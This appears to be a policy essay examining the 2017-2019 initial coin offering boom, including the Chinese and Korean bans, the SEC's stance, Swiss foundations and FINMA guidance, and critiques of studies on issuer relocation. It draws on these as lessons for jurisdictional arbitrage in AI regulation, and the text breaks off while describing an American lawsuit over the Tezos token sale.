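# Lessons from the initial coin offering boom for jurisdictional arbitrage in AI regulation

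## Initial coin offerings and the choice of country

An initial coin offering (ICO) is a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public to fund a project. Buyers usually pay in cryptocurrency, through a website that anyone can open. ICOs were rare before 2017, boomed in 2017 and 2018, and had dwindled by late 2019. Governments disagreed about how to regulate them. China and South Korea banned them in September 2017, American regulators applied a securities law from 1933, and Switzerland and Singapore explained to issuers (the companies and foundations that create and sell tokens) how existing rules would apply. An issuer that disliked one country's rules could register in another.

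Jurisdictional arbitrage means placing an activity under one country's law to avoid a stricter law elsewhere. A country that attracts the activity by regulating it more lightly, or just more clearly, is a haven. Legislators drafting rules for artificial intelligence now hear the same warning that securities regulators heard in 2017, that a strict law will only send companies abroad. The ICO boom is over, so one can check how far that warning came true and which of the regulators' actions made a difference.

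### How a token sale worked

Founders began by posting a white paper online that described the project and the part tokens would play in it. The white paper took the place of a prospectus, the disclosure document that securities law requires from a company selling shares, but had little of its content. *The ICO Gold Rush* (Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues, 2019) examines more than 1,000 white papers. About 22 per cent gave no information on the issuing entity, and 31 per cent gave none on the people behind it. The paper traces this habit to the early days, when investors typically knew the developers personally, but the habit persisted after strangers started buying.

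The founders also needed a legal entity, such as a company or a foundation, to issue the tokens and hold the proceeds. They could register it wherever the law suited them. An entity's legal seat is the country where it is registered, which may differ from where its staff, computers or customers are.

The tokens came from a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that automatically carries out its terms when a specified event occurs. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central administrator. Most issuers used Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. In a typical sale, the buyer sent ether to the contract, and the contract credited the buyer with tokens at a rate the issuer had set in advance. Some issuers took bitcoin or dollars instead. More than half of the offerings that Zetzsche and colleagues studied had sold tokens to a private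 group before the public sale opened.

ICOs could raise money very fast. *Initial Coin Offerings* (Perry, Zhang and Thawani, 2018) cites FirstBlood, an e-sports platform that raised more than $5.5 million in under a minute. The paper notes that companies listing on a stock market normally have substantial revenue and that venture capital funds often want at least a working prototype, whereas an ICO could succeed before the product existed.

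The last step was a listing on a cryptocurrency exchange, where buyers could resell their tokens. Many had bought them for that purpose. Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, in *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, describe the typical ICO investor as a speculator who puts in a small sum, does no fundamental research and sells before the developers have built anything. Exchanges were therefore gatekeepers, meaning intermediaries on which the activity depended, and regulators could put pressure on them when they could not find the issuer.

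Registering the entity was the only step that had to happen in a particular country, and buyers often could not tell where that was. Fewer than a third of the white papers gave the issuer's name, country and address together, and even fewer explained which law governed the sale, so a buyer with a complaint might not have known where to take it.

### Size of the boom

The usual figures come from PwC's *6th ICO / STO Report* (2020). PwC counted only completed offerings for which it could find the amount raised.

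| Year | Completed offerings | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49 | $0.25 billion |
| 2017 | 552 | $7.0 billion |
| 2018 | 1,132 | $19.7 billion |
| 2019 (January to October) | about 380 | $4.1 billion |

EOS, a blockchain project, raised $4.1 billion and the messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion, together nearly 30 per cent of the 2018 total. PwC lists EOS under the Cayman Islands and Telegram under the British Virgin Islands, so these two small territories come first and second in its 2018 ranking by money raised. They had only 25 and 21 offerings, compared with 147 in Singapore and 96 in the United States. A ranking like this is a poor guide to where developers worked or where buyers lived.

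Fundraising fell as abruptly as it had risen. Issuers raised an average of $653 million a month from January to May 2019, a figure inflated by the exchange Bitfinex's $1 billion sale, and $171 million a month from June to October.

Zetzsche and colleagues put the total much higher, at more than $50 billion by the end of 2018. They measured offerings by the maximum that issuers announced they would accept. Many sales presumably fell short of that maximum, which may explain part of the gap. PwC's series is more cautious and more widely used, but neither includes money that issuers raised without announcing the amount.

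Fraud was common. Bellavitis and colleagues cite a study of 1,393 offerings from September 2016 to July 2018 in which researchers identified 274 cases of suspected or confirmed fraud, about a fifth of the sample. Not all of these cases involved dishonest issuers, because the researchers also counted attacks by outsiders, such as phishing emails that tricked buyers into sending their ether to a thief. They also relied partly on press reports. Still, fraud makes it harder to explain why issuers chose particular countries, because a swindler and an honest founder worried about legal risk could easily have used the same offshore registry.

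### When a token counts as a security

Lawyers wary of ICOs worried mainly about securities law. A security is a tradable financial claim such as a share or a bond. In the United States, anyone who offers one to the public must register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, or qualify for an exemption. Registration requires disclosure, costs money and takes time, and these were most of the burdens that founders avoided by using an ICO. The statutory definition of a security includes the vague term "investment contract", and the argument over tokens has largely been about what that term covers.

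Their meaning comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company sold narrow strips of a Florida citrus grove, many of them to guests at its own hotel, and offered each buyer a contract under which a sister company would tend the trees, pool the fruit and pay out a share of the profit. On paper these were land sales. The Court looked at the economic substance and held that the buyers had invested in a business. Lawyers usually split its test into four parts:

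1. a person invests money
2. in a common enterprise
3. with an expectation of profit
4. that is to come from the efforts of others.

The Court required the expected profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts loosened this. It is now enough that other people's managerial work decides whether the enterprise succeeds.

During the boom, Munchee, a company with a restaurant-review app, tried to raise $15 million by selling "MUN" tokens, which users could also earn by writing reviews. After the SEC contacted it in November 2017, the company stopped the sale and agreed to refund its buyers, according to Fortune's *SEC Halts This Restaurant Review App's Initial Coin Offering* (2017). The buyers had put in money, and the value of everyone's tokens depended on the same app. Munchee had also told them that its own work would push up the price and that the tokens would trade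 on secondary markets. The SEC concluded that buyers could reasonably expect a profit from Munchee's efforts, and that the tokens were therefore securities, even if they had a use inside the app.

Issuers had tried to get round this by selling "utility tokens", which give access to a product or service rather than a stake in a company. On the listing site ICObench, 96 per cent of offerings appeared as utility tokens. When Zetzsche and colleagues classified their own sample by what the tokens did, the share was 45 per cent. The two samples differ, and the site may have applied the label by default, but Zetzsche and colleagues also note that issuers had an obvious incentive to use it, since utility tokens attract the least attention from financial regulators.

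US policy has since become more favourable to issuers. In a March 2026 interpretation, the SEC (2026) sorted tokens into five categories and said that three of them (digital commodities, collectibles and tools) are not securities in themselves. Its list of digital commodities now includes Tezos, whose July 2017 token sale from Switzerland raised $232 million. The Howey test remains binding, so an issuer can still turn the sale of such a token into an investment contract by promising managerial work from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit, as many white papers did in 2017.

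### Moving one part and leaving the rest

Founders could not know at the time how this would turn out. The SEC had reported in July 2017 that tokens from one early project, The DAO, were securities, and many founders hoped that calling their own tokens "utility" tokens would keep them from being treated the same way. Others preferred not to rely on that label. A late-2017 Reuters story, carried by Asian Legal Business, quotes Arran Stewart, co-founder of the American employment platform Job.com, on the advice of the company's lawyers: "for safety, the ICO should be done outside the US". Job.com planned its sale in the Cayman Islands. Of 15 start-ups that Reuters interviewed, only one had sold its tokens in the United States. VentureBeat reported that a study by PwC and the Crypto Valley Association, a Swiss industry group, also found that many ICOs involved American entrepreneurs who had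 gone overseas because of regulatory uncertainty at home.

Entrepreneurs whose offerings had "gone overseas" often had not moved themselves. Bharath Rao, who ran Leverj, a platform for trading cryptocurrency futures, was based in San Diego but sold its tokens from the Seychelles. Rao explained to Reuters that the country "has not issued anything negative on crypto". Another company, BANKEX, had registered in Delaware and planned to make its offering in the Cayman Islands.

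Issuers could choose their country this way because an ICO had at least four parts that could each be in a different place: the legal seat, the staff, the money and the buyers. The legal seat could change with some paperwork. The staff could stay at home and write code. The money was ether or bitcoin, which is recorded on a ledger with copies around the world and can cross a border without a bank, though an issuer that wanted to pay salaries in dollars still needed one. The buyers could be anywhere, and the issuer often did not know where. A company that moves a factory to a country with laxer rules has to move its machines and hire new workers, and that expense discourages it from moving. A token issuer paid almost nothing to move, provided that only the legal seat had to move.

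Moving only a company's registration has limited benefits for its founder. After the new registration in the Seychelles, Rao still lived in California, within reach of American authorities. Soliciting American buyers could also have brought the offering under US law, which forbids using the mails and interstate commerce to offer unregistered securities and can apply to offshore sellers. Arbitrage also requires rules that differ between countries. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, told Reuters that "hopping" from one EU country to another would be largely futile, because the EU's supervisory authority had taken the same view of ICOs as BaFin.

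So more than one government usually has some hold on a company that relocates. Four positions recur:

- The origin country is the state a company comes from. It can act against the founders, their assets or the technology they take with them (origin-country control).
- The host country is the state the company has moved to, which can license, inspect or expel it (host-country supervision).
- The buyer country is any state where customers live. It can enforce its law on sales to them wherever the seller has registered, often through gatekeepers such as exchanges (buyer-country enforcement).
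- The supplier country controls an input that the activity cannot do without (supplier-country control).

For Rao, the origin country was the United States and the host country was the Seychelles. If Americans bought Leverj tokens, the United States was also a buyer country, which gave it two separate grounds to act, while the Seychelles had one. Almost no country was in the supplier's position, because a token sale ran on a public blockchain and freely available code, and no government could ration either.

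Like an issuer, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time) may have its legal seat, research staff, investors and users in different countries. It also has the trained model, which is a file, and the data centres that provide training compute, the computing power used to create a model as opposed to running it for users. Those data centres are large and full of advanced chips, so a supplier country is also involved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Each country where those people live is a buyer country in the terms above.

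## Where issuers went after the 2017 crackdowns

The SEC's report on The DAO and the bans in China and South Korea came within ten weeks of one another in 2017. Issuers could change their legal seat cheaply, so one would expect displacement, meaning that activity stops in a country that tightens its rules and reappears in another. Some activity did reappear elsewhere, but how much is harder to determine. The two teams of researchers who tried to measure the effects published headline numbers that their data only partly support.

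### The DAO Report and the two bans

The DAO, the project behind the SEC's report, was an investment fund whose token holders, rather than conventional managers, were to vote on which projects received money. It raised $143 million in May 2016, and PwC's *4th ICO / STO Report* (2019) lists it under Switzerland. On 25 July 2017 the SEC (2017) announced that it had concluded the fund's tokens were securities. It brought no charges and said it wanted to caution the industry. It stressed that the duty to register applied whether the seller was an ordinary company or a "virtual" organisation, and whether buyers paid in dollars or ether. Platforms where people traded such tokens also had to register unless they were exempt.

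American founders could therefore still sell tokens lawfully, if expensively, at home, whereas founders in China could not. On 4 September seven Chinese government agencies jointly banned fundraising through token offerings. The ban took effect at once, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2017). Issuers had to stop and return the money they had already raised. Companies that persisted risked losing their websites, mobile apps and business licences, according to *China's Central Bank Is Banning Initial Coin Offerings* (Meyer, 2017). The central bank did not specify how issuers should repay investors (TechCentral, *China bans initial coin offerings*, 2017).

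Caixin Global's *China Claws Back at Cryptocurrencies With Ban on Initial Coin Offerings* (2017) cites an unnamed source on what central bank staff concluded after reading a large number of white papers before the ban. They found that more than 90 per cent of offerings might involve fraud or illegal fundraising, and that fewer than 1 per cent had put the money into actual projects. Illegal fundraising need not involve deceit, so the 90 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many issuers committed fraud.

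South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) followed on 29 September. Its officials said ICOs violated capital market law, and its vice-chairman complained of money flowing in a "nonproductive speculative direction" (quoted in Bellavitis et al.).

### Korean companies with foreign addresses

Korean companies kept raising money, but through entities abroad. In 2018 the Korean technology newspaper ETNews counted about 100 firms that had held ICOs in other countries or planned to. ICON, a blockchain network built by the Korean company theloop, held its sale in Switzerland and raised about 100 billion won ($93.5 million). Hdac, a Hyundai BS&C project, also chose Switzerland and raised about 280 billion won ($262 million). Others went to Singapore, Hong Kong, Estonia or Gibraltar.

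The destinations are less certain than such a list suggests. ETNews names MediBloc, a health-data start-up, among the companies that left for Singapore, but also reports that it issued its token in Gibraltar and earned 30 billion won ($28 million). Both may be true, since a company can register in one place and issue in another. The newspaper also had no count from before the ban, so its figure of 100 may include firms that would have based themselves abroad anyway.

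In a survey between September and November 2018, the FSC's executive arm, the Financial Supervisory Service, approached 22 of 24 companies that had held ICOs or announced plans for one. It asked 52 questions, including why the company had held its ICO abroad, how many tokens it had set aside for Korean residents and how it had advertised in Korea, according to Decenter, a Korean news site.

The survey answers described companies whose operations had mostly stayed in Korea. Firms had set up paper companies, often foundations, in Singapore and elsewhere to collect the funds, while the Korean parents wrote the software and ran the advertising. ETNews' *South Korean Government Announces Results from Factual Surveys Done on ICO Companies* (2019) reports that officials concluded most of the money had come from Korean investors. Crowdfund Insider's *Korean Government Upholds ICO Ban* cites findings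 that the companies typically started with less than 10 million won (about $9,000) of their own and had an average staff of three, including executives.

Together they had raised 566.4 billion won (about $506 million), an average of 33 billion won each, which implies that about 17 of the 22 had raised money. None had a commercial product, and most refused to tell the authorities how they had spent the money.

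The FSC had a ban to defend, and 22 companies are a small part of the 100 that ETNews counted. Even so, the FSC asked companies directly where their buyers were, which country rankings leave out. The survey also weakens a common complaint in the Korean press at the time, that the ban was driving national wealth abroad. ETNews put the loss in corporate taxes and other opportunity costs at 100 billion won. Korea may well have lost tax revenue and legal fees, but if Korean savers were the main buyers, most of the capital came from Korea.

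South Korea thus remained both the source of these sales and their main market. In January 2019 the government kept the ban, arguing that even publishing guidelines would look like official approval and could restart speculation. It said it would refer suspected violations of existing law to investigators.

### The country rankings of 2017 and 2018

The rankings by PwC and the Crypto Valley Association record only where an offering was registered or said it was located. For 2017 they put the United States first by money raised, Switzerland second and Singapore third. Swissinfo's *Offshore havens challenge Switzerland for swelling ICO funds* gives Switzerland's total as $1.46 billion, about 21 per cent of the $7.0 billion PwC counted worldwide. PwC's later full-year figures show a quite different order for 2018.

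| Country, 2018 | Raised ($ million) | Share of money | Completed offerings | Share of offerings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 4,997 | 25% | 25 | 2% |
| British Virgin Islands | 2,294 | 12% | 21 | 2% |
| Singapore | 2,109 | 11% | 147 | 13% |
| United States | 1,456 | 7% | 96 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 916 | 5% | 93 | 8% |
| Switzerland | 894 | 5% | 69 | 6% |
| Estonia | 651 | 3% | 73 | 6% |
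| Hong Kong | 428 | 2% | 39 | 3% |
| Lithuania | 282 | 1% | 11 | 1% |
| Canada | 248 | 1% | 17 | 2% |

The Caribbean's lead over the United States and Switzerland depends on two sales, EOS and Telegram, so it is weak evidence that issuers fled there. Without those sales, the Cayman Islands would have raised $897 million, almost exactly as much as Switzerland, and the British Virgin Islands $594 million. Singapore would have come first and the United States second. The 2017 crackdowns cannot have driven EOS offshore, because its sale opened in June 2017, a month before the DAO Report. The sale ran for most of a year, and PwC counts the whole sum under 2018 because it ended then.

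Switzerland's fall is just as misleading, because its share of the money dropped from 21 per cent in 2017 to 5 per cent in 2018 while its share of the world's offerings stayed at about 6 per cent. Swissinfo gives an average of $44 million per Swiss offering in 2017, which implies about 33 offerings that year, compared with 69 in 2018. Five sales (Hdac, Tezos, Sirin Labs, Bancor and Polkadot) brought in about $946 million, nearly two-thirds of the Swiss total for 2017, and nothing of that size followed. Hdac, a Korean project, made up about 18 per cent of the total on its own. Daniel Diemers of PwC, who co-wrote the study, warned at the time that such tables make sense only over the long term, with enough cases to even out the anomalies.

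Some issuers did choose the Caribbean for its lighter rules. In Crowdfund Insider's *Why Have Offshore Financial Centres Become the Home of ICOs?*, Jeffrey Kirk of the offshore law firm Appleby called staying outside securities regulation a huge advantage for issuers, but denied that the purpose was to avoid the authorities. The article is by Lorna Smith, who then headed the body that promotes the British Virgin Islands as a financial centre. Kirk and Smith both had a service to sell, but they are still useful sources on what their clients wanted. However, the two territories together hosted only about 4 per cent of the year's offerings.

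### A rush of offerings, then a decline

Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker tried to measure how the Chinese and Korean bans affected other countries. They started with 5,609 offerings on the listing site ICObench and kept the 3,838 with enough information. They then counted offerings per country per quarter, from the third quarter of 2015 to the third quarter of 2019, in up to 108 countries. The sample excludes China and South Korea.

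They describe each country's offerings with three variables:

- The pre-ban slope counts quarters from 1 up to 8, in the second quarter of 2017, and then stays at 8.
- The ban variable is 0 until the second quarter of 2017 and 1 from the third quarter on, for every country alike.
- The post-ban slope is 0 before the bans, 1 in the third quarter of 2017, 2 in the next quarter, and so on.

For the number of offerings, the equation is roughly:

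log(expected offerings next quarter) = country effect + a × pre-ban slope + b × ban + c × post-ban slope + controls

The controls include the price of Bitcoin, Google searches for ICOs, news coverage, national income and thefts from exchanges. All predict offerings one quarter ahead. The team ran similar equations for the money raised and for ICObench reviewers' ratings of each offering on a scale from 1 to 5. Low-rated offerings scored 2 or less and high-rated ones 4 or more.

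| Outcome | Pre-ban slope (a) | Ban (b) | Post-ban slope (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offerings | 0.863* | 0.606* | −0.245* |
| Low-rated offerings | 0.883* | 0.847* | −0.603* |
| High-rated offerings | 0.132 | 1.042 | −0.080 |
| Average rating | −0.011 | −0.160 | 0.065* |
| Money raised (log) | 0.588* | 0.185 | −0.608* |

An asterisk marks a coefficient that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In the first three rows, taking a coefficient's exponential and subtracting one gives the percentage change. Offerings rose by 83 per cent at the time of the bans (coefficient 0.606), then fell by about 21 per cent per quarter (−0.245). Low-rated offerings jumped by 133 per cent, then fell by 45 per cent per quarter. Money raised did not jump, so investors apparently did not respond as founders did. The average rating was about 2.55 at the time of the bans and then rose by 0.065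 per quarter.

Bellavitis and colleagues attribute the rush to fear of new bans rather than to relocation. In their account, founders in other countries expected their own governments to copy China and hurried to sell first. Weak projects could hurry most easily, because good ones take time to prepare. The bans then damaged the reputation of ICOs everywhere, and fewer founders and investors came forward. The study is about how one country's rules change what people do in another, and it offers little evidence on where Chinese and Korean issuers went.

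The later decline is better supported than the rush, since it appears in every version of the count model. In one alternative version, which treats the correlation between quarters differently, the ban coefficient for the rush falls to 0.307 with a standard error of 0.199, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The claim that the rush consisted of weak projects is also less certain, because the main model estimates an even larger jump for high-rated offerings (1.042), though with a much wider margin of error. The alternative models do support the claim, showing no clear jump in high-rated offerings. The expected drop in average rating right after the bans did not appear.

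The 83 per cent figure also overstates the initial jump, because the post-ban slope variable already equals 1 in the quarter of the bans. The net jump is 0.606 − 0.245 = 0.361, or 43 per cent. On the same arithmetic, with the controls held equal, offerings were still 12 per cent above their starting level one quarter later and 12 per cent below it the quarter after that. The rush, if there was one, lasted about half a year.

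A bigger problem is that the pre-ban slope freezes at 8, so the model compares the period after the bans with a market that had stopped growing. Before the bans, the same model has offerings more than doubling every quarter, which makes a later rise of 43 per cent a slowdown. A continued boom is no better as a benchmark, because nobody would expect a market to double every quarter for long. The size of the "rush", and even its sign, therefore depends on the baseline chosen.

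The ban variable also switches on for every country in the same quarter, leaving no untreated countries for comparison. It therefore also captures everything else that changed worldwide after mid-2017. For example, Bitcoin reached about $20,000 in December 2017, but the model predicts that quarter's offerings from the previous quarter's Bitcoin price. Some of the estimated effect of the bans may come from the final, most extreme phase of the boom.

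### Fourteen extra European offerings a month

Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, looked for the effect of the DAO Report instead. They assembled offerings from January 2014 to December 2021 and counted them by month in eight regions of the world, which gives 768 region-months. Their model allows each region its own average and each month its own worldwide level. It then asks how far Europe departed from the other regions from July 2017 on:

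offerings = region effect + month effect + β × (Europe, from July 2017 on)

Sharma and colleagues estimate about 14 additional European offerings a month (β = 13.88, standard error 6.63), which they interpret as a substantial and persistent reallocation towards Europe. They do not claim that the DAO Report caused it.

One can test the number against their own totals.

| | January 2014 to June 2017 | July 2017 to December 2021 |
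|---|---|---|
| Europe | 109 | 1,008 |
| Rest of the world | 145 | 1,014 |
| Europe's share | 43% | 50% |

Europe already had the largest share of the market, at 43 per cent. At that share, it would have had about 868 of the 2,022 later offerings. It had 1,008, about 140 more, or 2.6 a month over 54 months.

The gap between 2.6 and 13.9 comes from the form of the model. Before July 2017, Europe had 2.6 offerings a month and the average other region had 0.5. Afterwards, the figures were 18.7 and 2.7. Europe therefore gained 16.1 a month and the average other region 2.2, a difference of 13.9, which matches the published estimate. The calculation assumes that without the DAO Report, Europe would have gained only as many offerings as the average other region, which started at one-fifth its size. But if a boom multiplies offerings by the same factor everywhere, the largest region gains the most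 offerings even if no issuer moves.

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues also compare growth rates. The coefficient is 0.280, which means Europe had 32 per cent more offerings than it would have had if it had grown as fast as everyone else. That is about 246 extra offerings, or 4.6 a month. The constant-share estimate is lower because it counts each relocated offering as a loss to another region, and is the more natural choice for a question about displacement. Both estimates still show a shift, but only a fraction of the headline figure.

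Sharma and colleagues ran a placebo test in which they treated each of the other regions in turn as the one affected. Europe's estimate was more than three times as large as the next one, and they take this as a sign that something unusual happened there. But Europe was also by far the largest region at the outset, so an additive model would give it the largest estimate in any worldwide boom.

North America gained about 1.3 more offerings a month than the comparison regions, though it should have fallen behind if the DAO Report had driven issuers out of the United States. This estimate has the same flaw as the European one, so it cannot prove that North America kept its share, but it is hard to reconcile with an exodus. In the data of Bellavitis and colleagues, the highest count for any country in any quarter is 101 offerings, in the United States in the last three months of 2017, just after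 the DAO Report.

The extra European offerings were also concentrated in a few places. When Sharma and colleagues excluded Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the estimate fell from 13.9 to 5.7. Several of these places were trying to attract issuers with guidance or new laws, so some of Europe's gain may have come from those policies rather than from the SEC's statements.

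Fundraising data are a poor check on where issuers went. Amounts are missing for 38 per cent of the projects, and the recorded total outside Europe after July 2017 is $5.1 billion, less than EOS and Telegram together raised.

### Separating one crackdown from another

Both studies place their break in the third quarter of 2017. Bellavitis and colleagues use quarterly data, so the DAO Report and both bans fall in the same quarter. Sharma and colleagues use monthly data, but only July and August 2017 lie between the DAO Report and China's ban. The other 52 months of their "after" period follow all the summer's main events, and the SEC's later cases too. Each team attributes the change it finds to its own event, but the other team's event could explain it equally well, and neither dataset can show which explanation is right.

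Both studies also have trouble measuring location. Sharma and colleagues assign a project to the country where its legal entity is registered, or to the country of its headquarters if they cannot find a registration. Bellavitis and colleagues use the country that ICObench reports. Under Sharma and colleagues' rule, a Korean team that registers a foundation in Singapore stays in Asia and does not count as having moved, while the same team with a Swiss foundation becomes European. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reflect legal domicile more than where the work happens. The Korean survey suggests that this limitation is large, because the work and most of the buyers stayed in Korea.

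There is good evidence that issuers moved their legal seats, and the best of it comes from Korea, where officials asked the companies. Europe's share of offerings rose by about seven percentage points after mid-2017. Offerings outside China and Korea fell from 2018 on, and weak projects disappeared faster than well-rated ones. The fall in Bitcoin's price and the growing number of enforcement cases are at least as plausible causes of that decline as the Chinese and Korean bans.

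Sharma and colleagues conclude from their result that a single country's crackdown may move risk without reducing it. In Korea much of the risk did not even move, because the people who stood to lose their money were still mostly Korean even though the foundations were in Singapore or Switzerland.

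## Switzerland and the Zug foundations

In 2014 the developers of Ethereum set up the Ethereum Foundation in Switzerland, and other issuers did the same, most often in the low-tax canton of Zug. The Korean projects ICON and Hdac later raised money in the country too. By late 2017, according to Swissinfo, Swiss foundations had taken in about a quarter of the more than $3 billion that ICOs had raised worldwide that year. Switzerland's rules were both lighter and clearer, so it is a useful case for examining which mattered more to issuers.

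### Giving the money to a board

A Swiss foundation is a legal entity that has no owners and holds assets for a stated purpose. Once the founders have handed over the assets, a board decides how to spend them, and a state supervisor can intervene if the board strays from the purpose.

A Swiss foundation is awkward for an entrepreneur. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2018) warned that a foundation's purpose is fixed for at least ten years, that the founder keeps almost no control, and that changing its domicile is slow and costly, if it is possible at all. IFLR's *Think ICO, think global* gives the example of a Dutch sportswear start-up that wants to spend its ICO proceeds on marketing in the Netherlands and production in China. Its founders could do so only if the council and the state supervisor agreed that this served the foundation's purpose.

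Issuers accepted these terms partly for tax reasons, since foundations pay no Swiss withholding tax. A foundation also has no shares, so a payment to it looks more like a gift than an investment. Buyers also benefited, because the developers could not simply take the money.

Georg von Schnurbein, co-author of a book on the governance of Swiss foundations, told Reuters that the public interest in such ventures was unclear to him. Inventors stood to profit from selling their work to a body that was supposed to be non-profit. The federal foundation supervisor had no particular reservations in 2017 and called the new foundations "business as usual", Swissinfo reported.

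### The Tezos sale and the fight over its foundation

Arthur Breitman designed Tezos, a blockchain meant to be easier to upgrade than Bitcoin or Ethereum. In 2015 he tried and failed to persuade a group of banks to fund it, and he and his wife Kathleen then turned to a token sale. They already had a Delaware company, Dynamic Ledger Solutions (DLS), which owned the code, and in 2017 they helped to create the Tezos Foundation in Zug to collect the money. Kathleen Breitman said they chose Switzerland because its regulator had "a sufficient amount of oversight but not like anything too crazy" (Neghaiwi, 2017, *Backroom battle imperils $230 million cryptocurrency venture*).

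The foundation was to raise the funds, buy DLS and release the code under a free licence. Once the network had run successfully for three months, DLS's shareholders would receive 8.5 per cent of the proceeds in cash, about $19.7 million, and 10 per cent of the tokens over four years. Buyers got much vaguer terms. The sale documents called their payments a "non-refundable donation" and warned that the developers might abandon the project.

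The Tezos sale opened on 1 July 2017 and raised about 66,000 bitcoin and 361,000 ether in 13 days, worth $232 million at the time. By October the coins were worth more than $400 million, and the foundation and the founders, Arthur and Kathleen Breitman, were in a dispute. Johann Gevers, the foundation's president, sat on the three-person board that held the money, while the Breitmans held the code and, according to Gevers, the foundation's website and email servers. The Breitmans' lawyer sent the other two board members a 46-page letter that accused Gevers of self-dealing and demanded his removal. Gevers called this character assassination and said the couple were treating the foundation as their private property.

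Neither side could launch the network alone. A group of supporters set up a rival foundation, T2, according to finews.asia's *Tezos Ups Ante in Foundation Fight*. Gevers stepped down on 22 February 2018, more than seven months after the sale, as Wieczner (2018) reported in Fortune. The launch could go ahead only after he left.

The foundation had kept the developers from controlling the money, as a foundation should, but for months nobody could use it for the project. The state supervisor was of little help because, according to the law firm MME (2021), this kind of supervision is not meant to settle management conflicts.

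### FINMA's three kinds of token

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority, FINMA, published guidelines for ICOs on 16 February 2018. In them, FINMA explained how existing law applied to a token according to its economic function.

| Type of token | What it gives the holder | What followed for the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A means of payment, with no claim on the issuer | Anti-money-laundering duties, but no securities law |
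| Utility | Access to an application or service | No securities law if the token already worked when issued and served only to give access |
| Asset | A claim on the issuer, such as a debt or a share of earnings | Securities law, including a prospectus where the Code of Obligations required one |

A token could belong to more than one type, and its issuer then had to meet the requirements of each. FINMA's utility type was narrower than issuers' use of the term, because most issuers sold tokens before the product existed. FINMA treated a utility token as a security if it also served as an investment when issued.

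Anti-money-laundering rules required issuers to check who their buyers were. An issuer could join a self-regulating organisation, an industry body that supervises such checks, or have a supervised Swiss intermediary receive the money. The prospectus requirements were lighter. Two lawyers at the Swiss firm Bär & Karrer wrote in IFLR's *Switzerland* that Swiss law required very little content in a prospectus, much less than EU law did, and that this did not provide adequate disclosure. An American founder whose token counted as a security in both countries therefore had good reason to prefer Zug.

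An issuer could also ask FINMA for a ruling before the sale by submitting a description of the project, the people behind it, the timetable, and the token's functions and attached rights. FINMA then told the issuer which laws applied, so a founder could know whether the plan needed a licence before taking any money.

### Envion and unlawful deposits

FINMA (2018) announced in July that it had opened proceedings against Envion AG, a cryptocurrency-mining company. It sent in an investigator and by March 2019 had established that Envion had taken more than 90 million francs from at least 37,000 investors, an average of about 2,400 francs each. Envion's EVN tokens gave holders a right to repayment after thirty years.

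Envion's tokens resembled bonds, but the company had not met the conditions for issuing bonds. The terms differed between investors, the prospectuses fell short of the legal minimum and Envion had no internal audit unit (FINMA, 2019). FINMA therefore classed the money raised as public deposits, which Envion had accepted without the required banking licence.

The ruling did little directly for investors. A court in Zug had already opened bankruptcy proceedings because of failings in the company's organisation, so FINMA took no further measures and left the assets to the canton's bankruptcy office. Matthias Woestmann, Envion's former chief executive, replied that FINMA had found no misappropriation (Swissinfo's *Watchdog confirms illegal activity by cryptocurrency firm Envion*). Still, the case shows that a Swiss address exposed an issuer to real supervision by the host country, and that such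 supervision is weak when it starts after investors have handed over their money.

### Banks that closed their doors

Banks were a more immediate constraint, and they gave few reasons for their decisions. An issuer holding ether still needed francs to pay its staff. Only a handful of Switzerland's 250 banks had ever accepted the cash proceeds of ICOs, including one large bank, Zürcher Kantonalbank (ZKB). *Switzerland seeks to regain cryptocurrency crown* (Irrera and Neghaiwi, 2018) reported that ZKB had closed the accounts of more than 20 companies. According to entrepreneurs and advisers, the closures began in October 2017, after the Tezos feud became public. One founder, who had lost accounts at three banks, said, "I cannot pay salaries because our money is caught up there."

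The banks worried that issuers had not checked where their buyers' money came from. They also worried about the SEC, because an ICO that was lawful in Switzerland might still have sold unregistered securities to Americans. Swissinfo's *Pressure builds on banks to offer Swiss crypto start-ups accounts* adds that Swiss banks remembered their long fight with the United States over tax evasion. So American law had some effect in Zug before any American court had ruled on a Swiss token sale.

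Some projects left Switzerland. Sweetbridge, a blockchain start-up, had set up a Swiss foundation and was close to getting an account at ZKB when the bank put its application on hold. Sweetbridge then moved its ICO to new entities in Gibraltar and Liechtenstein. Swiss law had not changed, so stricter regulation cannot explain the move. Leaving did not guarantee an account either. Bank Frick in Liechtenstein served about 160 crypto businesses but turned down 90 per cent of applicants, and it accepted only ICOs based in Switzerland or Liechtenstein.

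After the Swiss finance minister stepped in, the Swiss Bankers Association's *SBA guidelines on opening corporate accounts for blockchain companies* (2018) set out in September what a bank might ask of an issuer:

- evidence that the company was a working business with local substance, since the guidelines excluded companies that existed only on paper
- the name, address, nationality and date of birth of every buyer, whatever the amount
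- full identification of buyers from 15,000 francs, even where the law did not require it, and a thorough check above 100,000 francs
- measures to keep out buyers from countries the bank considered too risky
- in case of doubt about money-laundering law, FINMA's answer to an enquiry.

These demands went beyond the law in several places. A founder could satisfy FINMA with little more than a Swiss seat and a lawful token, but a bank following the guidelines expected an actual business in Switzerland, which is much harder to move through paperwork alone. But the guidelines did not bind the banks, and they gave issuers no right to an account.

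### An American court and a Swiss seller

Buyers of Tezos tokens sued in the United States, arguing that the sale was an unregistered securities offering. The lead plaintiff, Arman Anvari, lived in Illinois and had contributed 250 ether. The defendants included the Breitmans, DLS and the foundation. The foundation's terms provided for Swiss law and the courts of Zug, and treated the sale as taking place in Alderney, a small island in the English Channel where the foundation kept its software.

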